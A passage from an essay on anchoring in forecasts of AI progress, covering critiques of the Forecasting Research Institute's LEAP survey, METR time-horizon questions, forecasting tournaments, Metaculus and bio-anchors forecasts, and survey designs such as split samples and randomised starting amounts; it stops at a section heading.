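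Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario describes artificial general intelligence or something close to it, and that the question offered nothing slower. She worried that this scenario had an anchoring effect, and would have replaced it with one in which there is little or no progress.

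The missing option causes a problem even if it changes no one's beliefs. An expert who expects stagnation has to count it as slow progress, the nearest match. Her answer is correct, but readers can't distinguish her from someone who expects the dishwashing robots. The list biases her forecast only if it changes her expectations. She might take the slow scenario as the designers' view of the least that could happen, or start from it and adjust down too little. Scenarios aren't numbers, so this would be a framing effect that resembles anchoring, like the printed price range that may have drawn people's histograms of hotel prices towards its middle.

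Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the words "best matching" cover progress slower than the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. The reply addresses the missing option fairly well, at least once readers know about the wording. As Bouchard pointed out, it doesn't address anchoring, because a person can understand a question perfectly and still be influenced by its options.

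Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if most experts had thought the slow scenario absurdly fast, they would have put far more than 28% on it. Bouchard answered that no one can tell from the results of one version how another would have turned out. If 95% had gone to slow progress, people could equally have said that respondents had seen past the framing. She is right. A strong anchoring effect would also produce a low figure for slow progress, so that figure can't be evidence that there was no anchoring. Tereick also suggested looking for a mismatch with LEAP's questions that allow very low answers. That is a better approach, though Bouchard found the questions hard to compare one to one.

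A fourth option is to test the effect directly by showing a random half of the panel an additional scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. In theory this should only divide the 28% between the slow scenario and the new one. If the two together received 40%, the list of options would be influencing the forecasts for moderate and rapid progress too. The experiment couldn't show whether respondents took the options as hints or adjusted too little from them, but it would show how much the 23% for rapid progress depends on the list. Murphy said that LEAP would include tests of framing and that the institute would share results later. He also said additional scenarios make a survey longer and more tiring, which can lower the quality of the answers.

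Bouchard also noticed a problem unrelated to anchoring. The institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but respondents had forecast the panel's future votes. Her example was a question asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone would naturally answer about 100% whether they thought an eruption was 51% or 99% likely.

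Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is

$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 24\%$$

but the likeliest share is 10%. If she skims the question and thinks it asks for a probability, she says 20%. The same belief can therefore produce three different answers, and the published average may mix them. One of the panel's own forecasters admitted to having misread the question.

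By early December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. Bouchard gave much of the credit to a forum user called titotal, who had explained the error in detail and persuaded the institute to correct it. Titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and asking separately about the panel's votes. The institute had asked only about votes because it can check those forecasts in 2030 and reward accuracy, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true.

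Titotal's wording would tell readers what each expert believes, but experts would still see the same three scenarios and could still be anchored by them. A slower scenario would reduce the worry about anchoring, but the votes would be as hard to interpret as before. Critics confuse these two problems if they treat the whole dispute as evidence of anchoring, and so do defenders if they treat the corrected wording as a fix for anchoring.

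### A benchmark's current value

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question that started from a specific number. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of tasks. It then fits a curve for each AI system to predict success from task length, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds four times in five.

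The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Unless METR revises that measurement, at least half of the public's forecasts were already too low with more than seven months of the year left.

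The institute calls 1.5 hours the baseline in its summary but doesn't say whether the question showed forecasters that number, so we can't conclude that it kept everyone's forecasts too low. If they did see it, it was an informative anchor, and it is hard to work out how far it should have moved their forecasts.

Suppose that a forecaster expects the horizon to double every *d* months. About 8.4 months passed between the start of the survey and the end of the year, so her forecast should be

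$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/d} \text{ hours}$$

A doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours, the same as the median expert's answer, and a doubling time of four months gives 6.4 hours. An expert who believed in the slower rate and wasn't influenced by the 1.5-hour baseline would say 3.4. An expert who believed in the faster rate would also say 3.4 if they gave the baseline a weight of (6.4 − 3.4)/(6.4 − 1.5), or about 0.61. That weight is well within the range that anchoring experiments have found, so experts with very different views about AI progress could give the same answer.

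The institute could measure the effect of showing the baseline by adding a group that doesn't see it. Some of the difference between the groups' forecasts would come from learning, since people who don't follow METR's results might have guessed a current horizon of ten minutes or ten hours. The institute could therefore look separately at people who already knew the figure. If seeing it still moved their forecasts, learning would be an unlikely explanation. The institute could also compare the groups' accuracy at the end of the year. That isn't possible for HLMI forecasts, so short-range questions are a good place to study baselines, even for people who mainly care about distant ones.

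The survey also created an unplanned experiment, because only people who answered after 8 May could have known about the Mythos result. Comparing their forecasts with earlier ones would show how far forecasts moved when the best score doubled, though people who responded in the last three days may differ from the rest.

### Forecasts that stay close to the present

The fourth wave, from late 2025, offers more comparisons between forecasts and current values. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports these medians for experts:

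| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New hires at top tech companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million in 2030 |
| Capacity of the largest class of data centres | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW in 2030 |

The hiring forecast looks the most like anchoring, because it hardly changes over 15 years even though the share was 15% as recently as 2023. But a forecaster could reasonably think that AI had permanently lowered the demand for beginners, and some respondents wrote as much. To test for anchoring, the institute could show a random half of the panel only the current share, 7%, and show the other half the 2023 share as well. If the second group's forecasts for 2040 were much higher, that would mean the forecasts depend on which accurate figures the panel sees.

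The data-centre forecast is 2.6 times its starting value, so a current figure doesn't stop people from predicting large changes. But the International Energy Agency had projected between 62 and 108 GW for 2030, and the median forecasts of the public (83 GW), superforecasters (86 GW) and experts (92 GW) were close to the midpoint of that range, 85 GW. Respondents may have followed the projection or reasoned from the same construction plans as the agency.

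On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's summary noted that the best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, or about 7%. The expert forecast for 2026 therefore meant solving one more problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five in total. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on several other benchmarks.

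Anchoring on the current score could explain these underestimates, but so could expecting steady gains when progress is accelerating, or ordinary caution about a new technology. Repeated errors in the same direction are worth correcting whatever their cause, but they don't show that hiding the current score would correct them. People who didn't know that the best models were solving one problem in 15 might have guessed that the score was 2% or 50%, and their forecasts might not have been any better.

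### When a baseline is worth showing

A baseline informs the people who lack it and pulls everyone, including people who already knew it. Whether it improves a survey's result depends partly on the number of respondents. If individual forecasts scatter around their average by *s*, and all share a bias of *b*, the typical error of an average of *n* independent forecasts is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

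Averaging forecasts reduces their scatter but not a bias they share. Suppose that without a baseline, forecasts of the time horizon have a scatter of 4 hours and no shared bias, and that showing the baseline reduces the scatter to 1 hour but makes forecasts half an hour too low on average. With 10 forecasters, the baseline cuts the typical error of the average forecast from 1.3 hours to 0.6, but with 100 it raises the error from 0.4 hours to 0.5. The errors are equal at 60 forecasters, so in this invented example the baseline would improve the average from a small expert panel but worsen that from a survey of thousands.

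The calculation understates the value of baselines because it assumes that uninformed people's errors cancel out, which they may not. If half the panel remembers a score from a year ago, and scores have been rising quickly, the group's forecasts will be biased low even if nobody shows it a number. Even a large survey might then benefit from an up-to-date baseline. This seems quite likely for a fast-moving benchmark, where telling people the current score probably does more good than harm.

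The case for giving a baseline is much weaker for the date of HLMI. That date has no current value to look up, and a benchmark score is little help in estimating it without a theory connecting the two. The only years a survey designer could give respondents as a starting point are other people's forecasts.

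## Earlier and published forecasts as anchors

Experts see other people's forecasts even when a survey doesn't show them any, and many have made forecasts of their own before. Either could act as an anchor. But outside an experiment, nobody assigns these forecasts at random, and an expert can have good reasons for staying close to an earlier forecast or a well-known one. Observational data can show that forecasts cluster and sometimes rule out an explanation, but they rarely identify the cause.

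### Forecasters and their own past dates

Someone anchored on her own past forecast would update too little. Suppose a researcher once said 2062, and the evidence since then should bring her to 2040. If she gives her old date a weight of 0.4, she says 2049. When an interviewer asks again a few years later, she gives 2049 the same weight and says 2044, although there is no new evidence. Updating too little therefore produces a run of revisions in the same direction. If she took full account of the evidence each time, her next revision would be as likely to go one way as the other, whatever her last one was.

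Detecting such a run requires at least three forecasts from the same person. Zhang and colleagues collected two per person, in what they believed was the first attempt to ask the same people again for an AI forecast. In 2019 they contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to a usable earlier answer. These 49 people were asked the same HLMI question in the same format 3 to 3.5 years after the first time. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant.

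If the old answers had exerted a strong pull, the date should have stayed about where it was. Perhaps people remember a number of years instead of a date, but that doesn't fit either. In 2016 the group's date was 46 years away. Had everyone repeated their old number of years, the date would have drifted to about 2065, whereas in 2019 it was 57 years away. The returning group also moved further than the new sample, whose members had no earlier answer to stick to. The new sample's date was 2060, against 2058 for the whole 2016 survey when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed it with their own method. Anchoring on past answers predicts the reverse. (The new sample's looser definition of HLMI may have hidden a similar move towards later dates.)

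With 49 people, this is only weak evidence against anchoring. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two question formats separately, the answers had changed significantly in the fixed-years format (p = 0.03) but not in the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.86). This doesn't show that people in the fixed-probabilities format, who gave a number of years, remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. A high p-value would also result if half of them had moved earlier and half later, and a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't show that the two groups differed.

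The long gap is the main reason to expect little effect here. In experiments that used anchors to shift people's beliefs, the effects lasted several days. Few researchers will remember the answer they gave in a long questionnaire three years ago, so if they give a similar date again, it is more likely because their reasons haven't changed. People are more likely to anchor on their own number when they revise a forecast every few weeks with the old figure in front of them, or when they have defended a date in public.

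People can also be slow to catch up with the evidence when they have no earlier forecast of their own. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033. The new sample in 2019 said 2024. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on these games in March 2020, within six months of most of the 2019 answers. The new sample was much closer but still too late, even though its members had made no 2016 forecasts to anchor on.

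Willingness to update is associated with accuracy on short-range questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters in that project, which competed in a tournament run for US intelligence agencies, spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Frequent updating may have made them accurate, or conscientious people may do more of everything that helps. Those forecasters also got feedback, unlike people who forecast HLMI.

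### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the source of the experiment with lightning and newborn presidents, shows how forecasters respond to each other's numbers. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked through four stages in four months. They submitted their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups and let them resubmit after a discussion. The exchange between the two types came later. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

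The tournament was meant to bring superforecasters and experts together on good predictions, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the results. But the tournament's own report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreements about AI. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the final median dates for "advanced AI" as 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Advanced AI meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other things.

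The two sides may have given each other's forecasts little weight. If each side moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the other's median, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − 2*w*) of its original size. A final gap of 14 years therefore implies a starting gap of 17.5 years if *w* was 0.1, or 35 years if *w* was 0.3. A fall from 35 years to 14 would hardly count as minimal convergence, so *w* was probably small. This inference is rough, because the phrase "minimal convergence" describes the whole tournament, including many questions about the risk of catastrophe, and only about 57 people answered the question about advanced AI.

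Other people's forecasts seem to have been weak anchors, but each participant had already committed to a number, which may have been a strong one. Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of embarrassment because the outcomes were so far away. This resembles selective recall, with the forecaster's own first answer as the anchor. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, so they may not have felt much pressure from the lower forecasts.

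Participants may also have had good reason not to move towards the other side's median. Someone who thinks the other side has misunderstood the question should give its median almost no weight, even after months of discussion. The same-type groups also make the result harder to interpret. If superforecasters moved towards the superforecaster median and experts towards the expert median, the tournament would have produced two tighter clusters that were no closer together. There could therefore have been a good deal of anchoring within each side even though the two sides moved little towards each other.

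A follow-up survey, which participants answered individually and without incentives, partly tests whether forecasters stick to their earlier numbers. In the tournament, superforecasters had given about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed. A few months later, they gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The definitions differ, but people determined to match their earlier answers would have noticed that they were giving a lower probability for a later deadline. One question, whether world economic output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, appeared in both the tournament and the survey. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% afterwards. This similarity is weak evidence of anchoring, because only 34 of the 78 superforecasters who answered the second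 time had answered the first time, so most had no earlier number to repeat.

Participants used published forecasts, and some said so. In its written rationale, one team suggested that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to Ajeya Cotra (whose forecasting model is discussed below), the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the users of the forecasting site Metaculus. It also cited forecasts of 2042 from Metaculus, 2059 from the ESPAI and roughly 2060 from the analyst Holden Karnofsky. The tournament's final medians, 2046 and 2060, are each close to one of these dates. But well-known dates were spread between 2042 and 2060, so almost any answer around the middle of the century would have been close to one.

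The tournament's participants may have borrowed from each other, but they didn't all make the same mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on questions that have since resolved, and reports that taking the median improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The median couldn't help that much if everyone's errors were the same. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, so a forecast that stays near an existing number isn't necessarily a bad one.

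### Crowd forecasts that everyone can see

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a single community forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Someone who visits such a site before making a forecast sees a number on the same scale as their own answer, based on hundreds of people's predictions.

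Too little updating would produce a long run of revisions in one direction, but so could a steady flow of surprising news. Suppose the evidence had justified 2033 all along, but each year's forecasters gave the previous year's median a weight of 0.7. The median would have gone from 2070 to 2059, then 2051, and would still have been at 2037 after six years. The real history can't have been so simple, because the evidence in 2020 was different. Large language models improved enormously over those years, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often moved quickly after major releases, which is how people respond to news. The mix of users may also have changed.

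Following the crowd would not be irrational. Sarma and colleagues describe the Metaculus forecast as well calibrated on questions that have resolved, so a newcomer with no special knowledge should give it considerable weight. The mobile-game experiment suggests that visible forecasts have an influence, but it doesn't show whether users of a forecasting site follow the crowd more than they should.

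If a forecasting site hid the community median when a question opened and revealed it later, researchers could compare the forecasts made before and after. If people follow the crowd, new forecasts should bunch more closely around the median once it is visible. But forecasts also tend to bunch as evidence accumulates, and people who answer in the first few days may be keener or better informed than those who come later. Hiding the median from a random half of users while showing it to the other half would remove both problems. On questions that resolve within a year or two, researchers could also score both groups to see whether seeing the median made forecasts more accurate.

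### Always about twenty years away?

People often complain that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In a 2015 paper on past predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala put this more precisely, writing that forecasters tend to place the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they make the forecast. Sarma and colleagues list this "moving horizon" among the known biases of expert forecasts, but warn that it rests on a limited dataset.

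If anchoring were responsible, the anchor would have to be a distance, not a date. Someone anchored on 2047 says 2047 in 2023 and again in 2033, so that AI comes closer every year. Someone anchored on "twenty years" says 2043 and then 2053. Recent group forecasts don't follow either pattern:

| Forecast | Made in | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
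| Metaculus | 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 2046 | 24 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| ESPAI | 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | about 2033 | 7 |

Definitions vary, so the rows are easier to compare within one source than between sources. Only three of the eight forecasts fall between 15 and 25 years. In the ESPAI, the distance from the survey to the forecast date shrank by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. It would have shrunk by eight years if respondents had been anchored on a fixed date, and not at all if they had been anchored on a fixed distance. The Metaculus median has moved from one side of the 15-to-25-year range to the other.

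These are recent medians of large groups, though, and the original claim concerned older predictions, many of which individuals had chosen to publish. Selection is an obvious alternative explanation for clustering in those older predictions. A person who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to write an article about it, and few people have expected it next year, so published dates would cluster in between even if forecasters didn't favour any particular number. The pattern can also depend on which predictions are included. By 2018, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality, according to a review of the field by Zhang and colleagues.

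The clustering of forecasts at about twenty years doesn't prove them wrong either. A forecast of twenty years was wrong in 1970, but one made in 2015 may still be right.

### Cotra's report and "AI 2027"

For several years the best-known single forecast was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It used the "biological anchors" method and put the date around the 2050s. Later forecasts have moved away from that date, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the report. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022, and most of the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This suggests the original date wasn't a powerful anchor, but the report could still have slowed this shift, since we don't know where forecasts would have gone without it.

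The 2022 tournament offers another way to look for a pull, because superforecasters estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar compares the resulting probabilities that the computation needed for transformative AI will be attainable:

| By | Cotra's 2020 inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The superforecasters' estimates were far from Cotra's, although at least some participants knew her work well enough to cite it. Reading it may have moved their estimates closer to hers, but not enough to produce agreement.

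The report's inputs may have had more influence than its date. *Astral Codex Ten* recounts that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023, both expected the effective computing power available for AI training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data suggest 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher one. Putting the later data into Davidson's model moves its date from 2043 to about 2030. Two forecasts that share a mistaken input will err in the same direction even if neither forecaster has seen the other's date.

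Most of the error came from one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Cotra wrote that she took published halving times "as anchoring points" and adjusted them upward. Her main source had found that the computation needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months. She thought progress on transformative AI would be slower, and settled on an improvement of about 30% a year, equivalent to halving every 32 months. The later estimate is a threefold improvement a year, or halving every seven or eight months. This was an open use of anchoring and adjustment, but the adjustment increased the error, since the original 16-month figure was closer to the later estimate.

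"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a more recent possible anchor. Its title puts a year in front of many people who never open it, but the experiments on incidental numbers suggest that merely seeing the title has little effect on forecasts. People who read the scenario have to think about the date, but they also get a detailed argument for it, so those who move their forecasts earlier may have been persuaded rather than anchored. Comparing forecasts from before and after its publication wouldn't isolate either effect, because new AI systems came out in the same months. Comparing readers with non-readers wouldn't either, since people who already expected AI soon were presumably more likely to read it.

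### When five forecasters agree

Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. This is true to the extent that the methods are independent, but forecasts made by one method can feed into another, as when the tournament team cited Metaculus, Cotra and the ESPAI in one rationale. Sarma and colleagues also mention a European assessment that arrived at similar dates after "reviewing the same evidence", so it offers a second opinion on that evidence but adds no new evidence.

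*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) explains why this matters with an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Ten advisers each tell the US president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If they all have the same information, ten answers of 70% are worth no more than one. If instead each adviser has a completely separate piece of evidence, and would have said 50% without it, the odds multiply to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the president should be nearly certain. Real groups fall in between. Tetlock found that making groups' combined forecasts considerably more extreme improved their accuracy in the intelligence tournament, so those forecasters must have had some separate information.

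The same problem arises with dates. Suppose that five forecasters publish 2037, 2039, 2041, 2043 and 2045, and that a famous forecast says 2035. They could have arrived at these dates in three ways:

- Shared evidence: each forecaster studied the same data on computing power and worked out her date without using the famous forecast.
- Deference: their own views were 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060, but they thought the famous forecaster knew more than they did and gave 2035 a weight of 0.6. For the first of them, 0.4 × 2040 + 0.6 × 2035 = 2037.
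- Anchoring: they had the same views as in the case of deference, and 2035 got the same weight, but only because they had it in mind when they answered.

The published dates are identical in all three cases. In the cases of deference and anchoring, the famous forecast has brought the median forward from 2050 to 2041 and cut the range from 20 years to 8. Further information would tell the cases apart:

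| New information | Shared evidence | Deference | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their answers before they saw 2035 | 2037 to 2045 | 2040 to 2060 | 2040 to 2060 |
| Their answers after learning that 2035 was a random number | 2037 to 2045 | 2040 to 2060 | Still close to 2035 |
| Their response when someone corrects the data on computing power | All the dates move | The dates move if the famous one does | Little change |

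Real forecasters probably mix all three. If they gave 2035 a weight of 0.4 from deserved trust and 0.2 from anchoring, a group that saw 2035 and knew it was random would answer between 2039 and 2055. The anchoring effect is the difference between that range and 2040 to 2060, and five people would be far too few to detect it.

Researchers would need to know what each forecaster thought beforehand, which forecasts she saw and when, and why she changed her mind. A published date alone provides none of this. The tournament's organisers collected first forecasts and written reasons, which is more than most sources offer. But participants chose which published forecasts to read, so these records can't show what the same people would have said after seeing a different number.

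## Asking without a shared first number: blank questions, split samples and randomised anchors

Survey designers, unlike people who study published forecasts, can decide what respondents read before answering. They can leave numbers out of the question, give different respondents different versions of it, or include a number chosen at random and measure how far the answers shift towards it.

### Leaving the number out

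The simplest approach is a blank question, with a text box and no example answer, suggested range or slider. The ESPAI largely works this way. Respondents typed their answers into text fields and, as Adamczewski notes, never saw the curves that the survey team later fitted to them. A slider would have shown everyone the same midpoint, which might have drawn answers towards it, as the printed price scale may have done in the hotel experiment.

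However, a question with a blank answer still has to name some years or some probabilities. Naming probabilities is probably safer, because the answer is then a year, which is on a different scale, although 90% may still act as a hint. A designer could go further by letting respondents choose any three years and give the chance of HLMI by each. The survey team would lose little, since it already fits a curve to each person's three points.

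Removing every number makes the question ambiguous. "When do you expect HLMI?" could mean the year by which it is 50% likely, the most likely year, or the average of all the possible years, weighted by probability. On the gamma curve from the earlier example (a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years), the most likely time is 8.5 years away, the median is 20 and the mean is 25.5. If respondents interpreted the question in all three ways, the resulting differences in their answers could be larger than an anchoring effect, so it is probably worth mentioning 50% in the question.

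Blank questions also have a reputation for putting people off. In *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998) note that open questions about money often go unanswered and attract some implausibly extreme replies. In *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data*, van Soest and Hurd (2004) report that in the same survey of older Americans, only about two thirds of the people who got an open question about last month's household spending gave a figure. Of those who did, 81% put their spending below $2,000, compared with 75% of those who gave only a range when the interviewer asked again. The people who leave a box blank may therefore differ from those who fill it in. In an AI survey, they might be the ones who think nobody can know the date.

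AI researchers seem much more willing to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question in the 2023 ESPAI answered it, according to AI Impacts. Even for the most skipped question, which asked how many years until AI research could be automated, 90% answered. These respondents had already agreed to take part, and the survey team paid many of them, so the comparison with a household survey is loose. But non-response doesn't look like a good reason to give experts example figures. Extreme answers aren't a good reason either, as long as the survey team reports medians.

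A blank question doesn't stop people from thinking of numbers on their own. The answers about household spending clustered at $500, $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) reports signs that people in a Spanish survey about the value of good health also anchored on easy-to-calculate fractions, such as a third, which no question had mentioned. Experts asked about HLMI will presumably think of 10, 20 and 50 years unprompted, and some will think of 2047.

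Unanchored answers can be wrong for other reasons too. The median household in the American survey reported spending $1,000 a month, while a separate survey that added up detailed categories of spending produced a figure of $1,224. Hurd and colleagues suspected that the gap came from a mixture of non-response, different ideas of what counts as spending, and mistakes.

### Asking first and showing the number later

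In a group discussion, the first person to give a date may anchor everyone else. To prevent this, an organiser can ask each expert to write down a date and their reasons privately, then show all the dates at once, hold the discussion, and ask for a second private answer. The 2022 tournament on existential risk followed roughly this order. It had no comparison group that saw other people's forecasts before making their own, so we can't tell from its results how much anchoring the private stage prevented.

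In this procedure, an expert's first answer may anchor their second, so the organiser should keep both answers instead of overwriting the first. The first answers better record what people thought independently, and they show how much the experts disagreed before they heard from each other. The second answers include whatever people learned from the discussion, along with any new anchoring.

Survey designers can treat a crowd forecast or a benchmark score in the same way. For METR's 80% time horizon, they might ask a forecaster to estimate today's longest horizon and predict the longest at the end of the year, then show her the actual current figure (1.5 hours in LEAP's example) and let her revise the prediction. Suppose she first says 45 minutes for today and 90 minutes for the end of the year. She expects the horizon to double, which from 1.5 hours would give 3 hours. If she revises her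 prediction to 3 hours, she has corrected her starting point and kept her view of progress. If she says 2 hours, she may have anchored on the baseline, or she may have concluded that some of the progress she expected has already happened.

For a benchmark score, the revised forecast is usually the better headline figure because it starts from the current value. For the date of HLMI, the first answer is more useful to readers who want to know whether experts agree independently.

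The main drawback is the extra time respondents spend answering the same question twice. A survey team could reduce this by asking only a random half of them for a second answer. It could also show different people different published forecasts, such as 2033 to some and 2047 to others. The revisions would then show how strongly people respond to a forecast, though not how much of that response is anchoring and how much is reasonable deference.

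### Splitting the sample and shuffling the questions

When a question has to contain a number, a survey team can write several versions and assign them at random. The ESPAI does this on a large scale, with most questions going to between 5% and 50% of respondents. It randomly assigns each person a version at each stage but keeps the fixed-years or fixed-probabilities format the same.

Splitting a sample between different wordings of a question shows how sensitive the answers are to the wording, with very little loss of overall precision. If a survey divides 1,000 people equally between four versions, the average for each version is about twice as uncertain as an average over all 1,000. But the average of the four versions is about as precise as if everyone had answered the same one.

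Averaging the versions is a much weaker remedy for anchoring. Suppose a group of experts would say 20 years without any anchor, but one version of the question pulls them to 24 and another to 30. The average is 27, which is further from 20 than the first version's answer. As with the ESPAI's two formats, averaging works only if the errors are in opposite directions and similar in size, and the survey team can't tell whether they are. Two versions that give identical dates could also share a bias.

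Changing the numbers between rounds of a survey can mislead more than using the same flawed version every time. The economist Michael Hurd analysed the Health and Retirement Study, a large American panel survey, and found signs of anchoring after it changed the first amounts in its questions about people's assets. A change in the question can then look like a change in wealth. As the expected dates in AI timelines get closer, it will be tempting to replace the spans of 10, 20 and 40 years with shorter ones. If the HLMI date then fell further, part of the fall could come from the new spans. The survey team could avoid this problem by giving the old spans to a random half of the respondents for at least one more round.

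Random question order deals with anchors that come from a respondent's own earlier answers. If a survey asks 1,000 people about five milestones in random order, about 200 of them will date HLMI first, so earlier answers can't have affected their HLMI dates. Comparing them with the other 800 would show whether earlier answers change HLMI dates. If they do, the headline estimate should come from the 200, because the whole sample's average still includes the effect of earlier answers. But shuffling also removes any benefit of a particular order, such as having respondents name the last occupation to be automated before they date FAOL.

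### Random starting points in household surveys

Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When people can't or won't say how much they spend, an interviewer may ask, "Was it $2,000 or more?" If they say yes, the interviewer might then ask about $5,000, and continue until the answer falls within a fairly narrow range. More people respond to these bracket questions than to an open question, but the first amount can act as an anchor. Hurd and colleagues begin their study with a 1993 remark by Daniel Kahneman: "Collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent."

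Their 1995 experiment randomly assigned 4,855 people to seven sets of questions with different amounts. Van Soest and Hurd show that the distribution of reported spending shifted with the first amount. If the amounts had made no difference, the same share of people should have ended up in each spending range whichever set they got.

Another possible reason is that people tend to say yes, which survey researchers call acquiescence or yea-saying. Someone who spends $1,500 a month and says yes automatically will appear to spend at least $2,000 if the questions start there, but won't be misclassified if they start at $1,000. This looks like anchoring because a higher first amount produces higher answers. Using a simple model that allowed for both kinds of mistake, van Soest and Hurd estimated that 17% of people said yes regardless of their spending, while only about 2% of the others answered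 the first question wrongly. They concluded that, after allowing for yea-saying, anchoring played only a minor role in answers to that question.

The wording can largely prevent this. In an experiment on house values that van Soest and Hurd describe, people who weren't in charge of their household's finances said yes much more often to "Would it be more than this amount?" than to a version that mentioned both "less than" and "more than". An AI survey should therefore ask whether HLMI will come before or after 2035, rather than whether it will come by 2035.

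Researchers who study what people would pay for things without a market price, such as a cleaner environment, ask whether a person would pay a certain amount and then ask about a higher or lower one. The first amount may influence the later answers, a problem they call starting-point bias. Herriges and Shogren, in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, modelled later answers as reflecting a mixture of the person's own value and the first amount. The first answer is still correct in that model, because moving a value part of the way towards an amount doesn't move it past that amount. Lechner, Rozan and Laisney (2003), in *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up*, instead assumed that the first amount changes a person's value before she answers the first question.

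Burone and Leitner recently estimated how much a first number influences later answers. They asked nearly 1,500 people in Spain whether they would give up part of their spending in exchange for perfect health. The first offer was set at random to 12.5%, 25% or 50% of spending, and a second offer depended on the first answer. They then asked everyone an open question about the most they would give up. The median answer was 40% in the group that started at 50%, but fewer than a fifth of the people who started at 12.5% gave an answer that high. Burone and Leitner estimated the weight on the first offer at 0.30, or 0.42 when they also allowed for the second offer.

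### Measuring the pull and removing it

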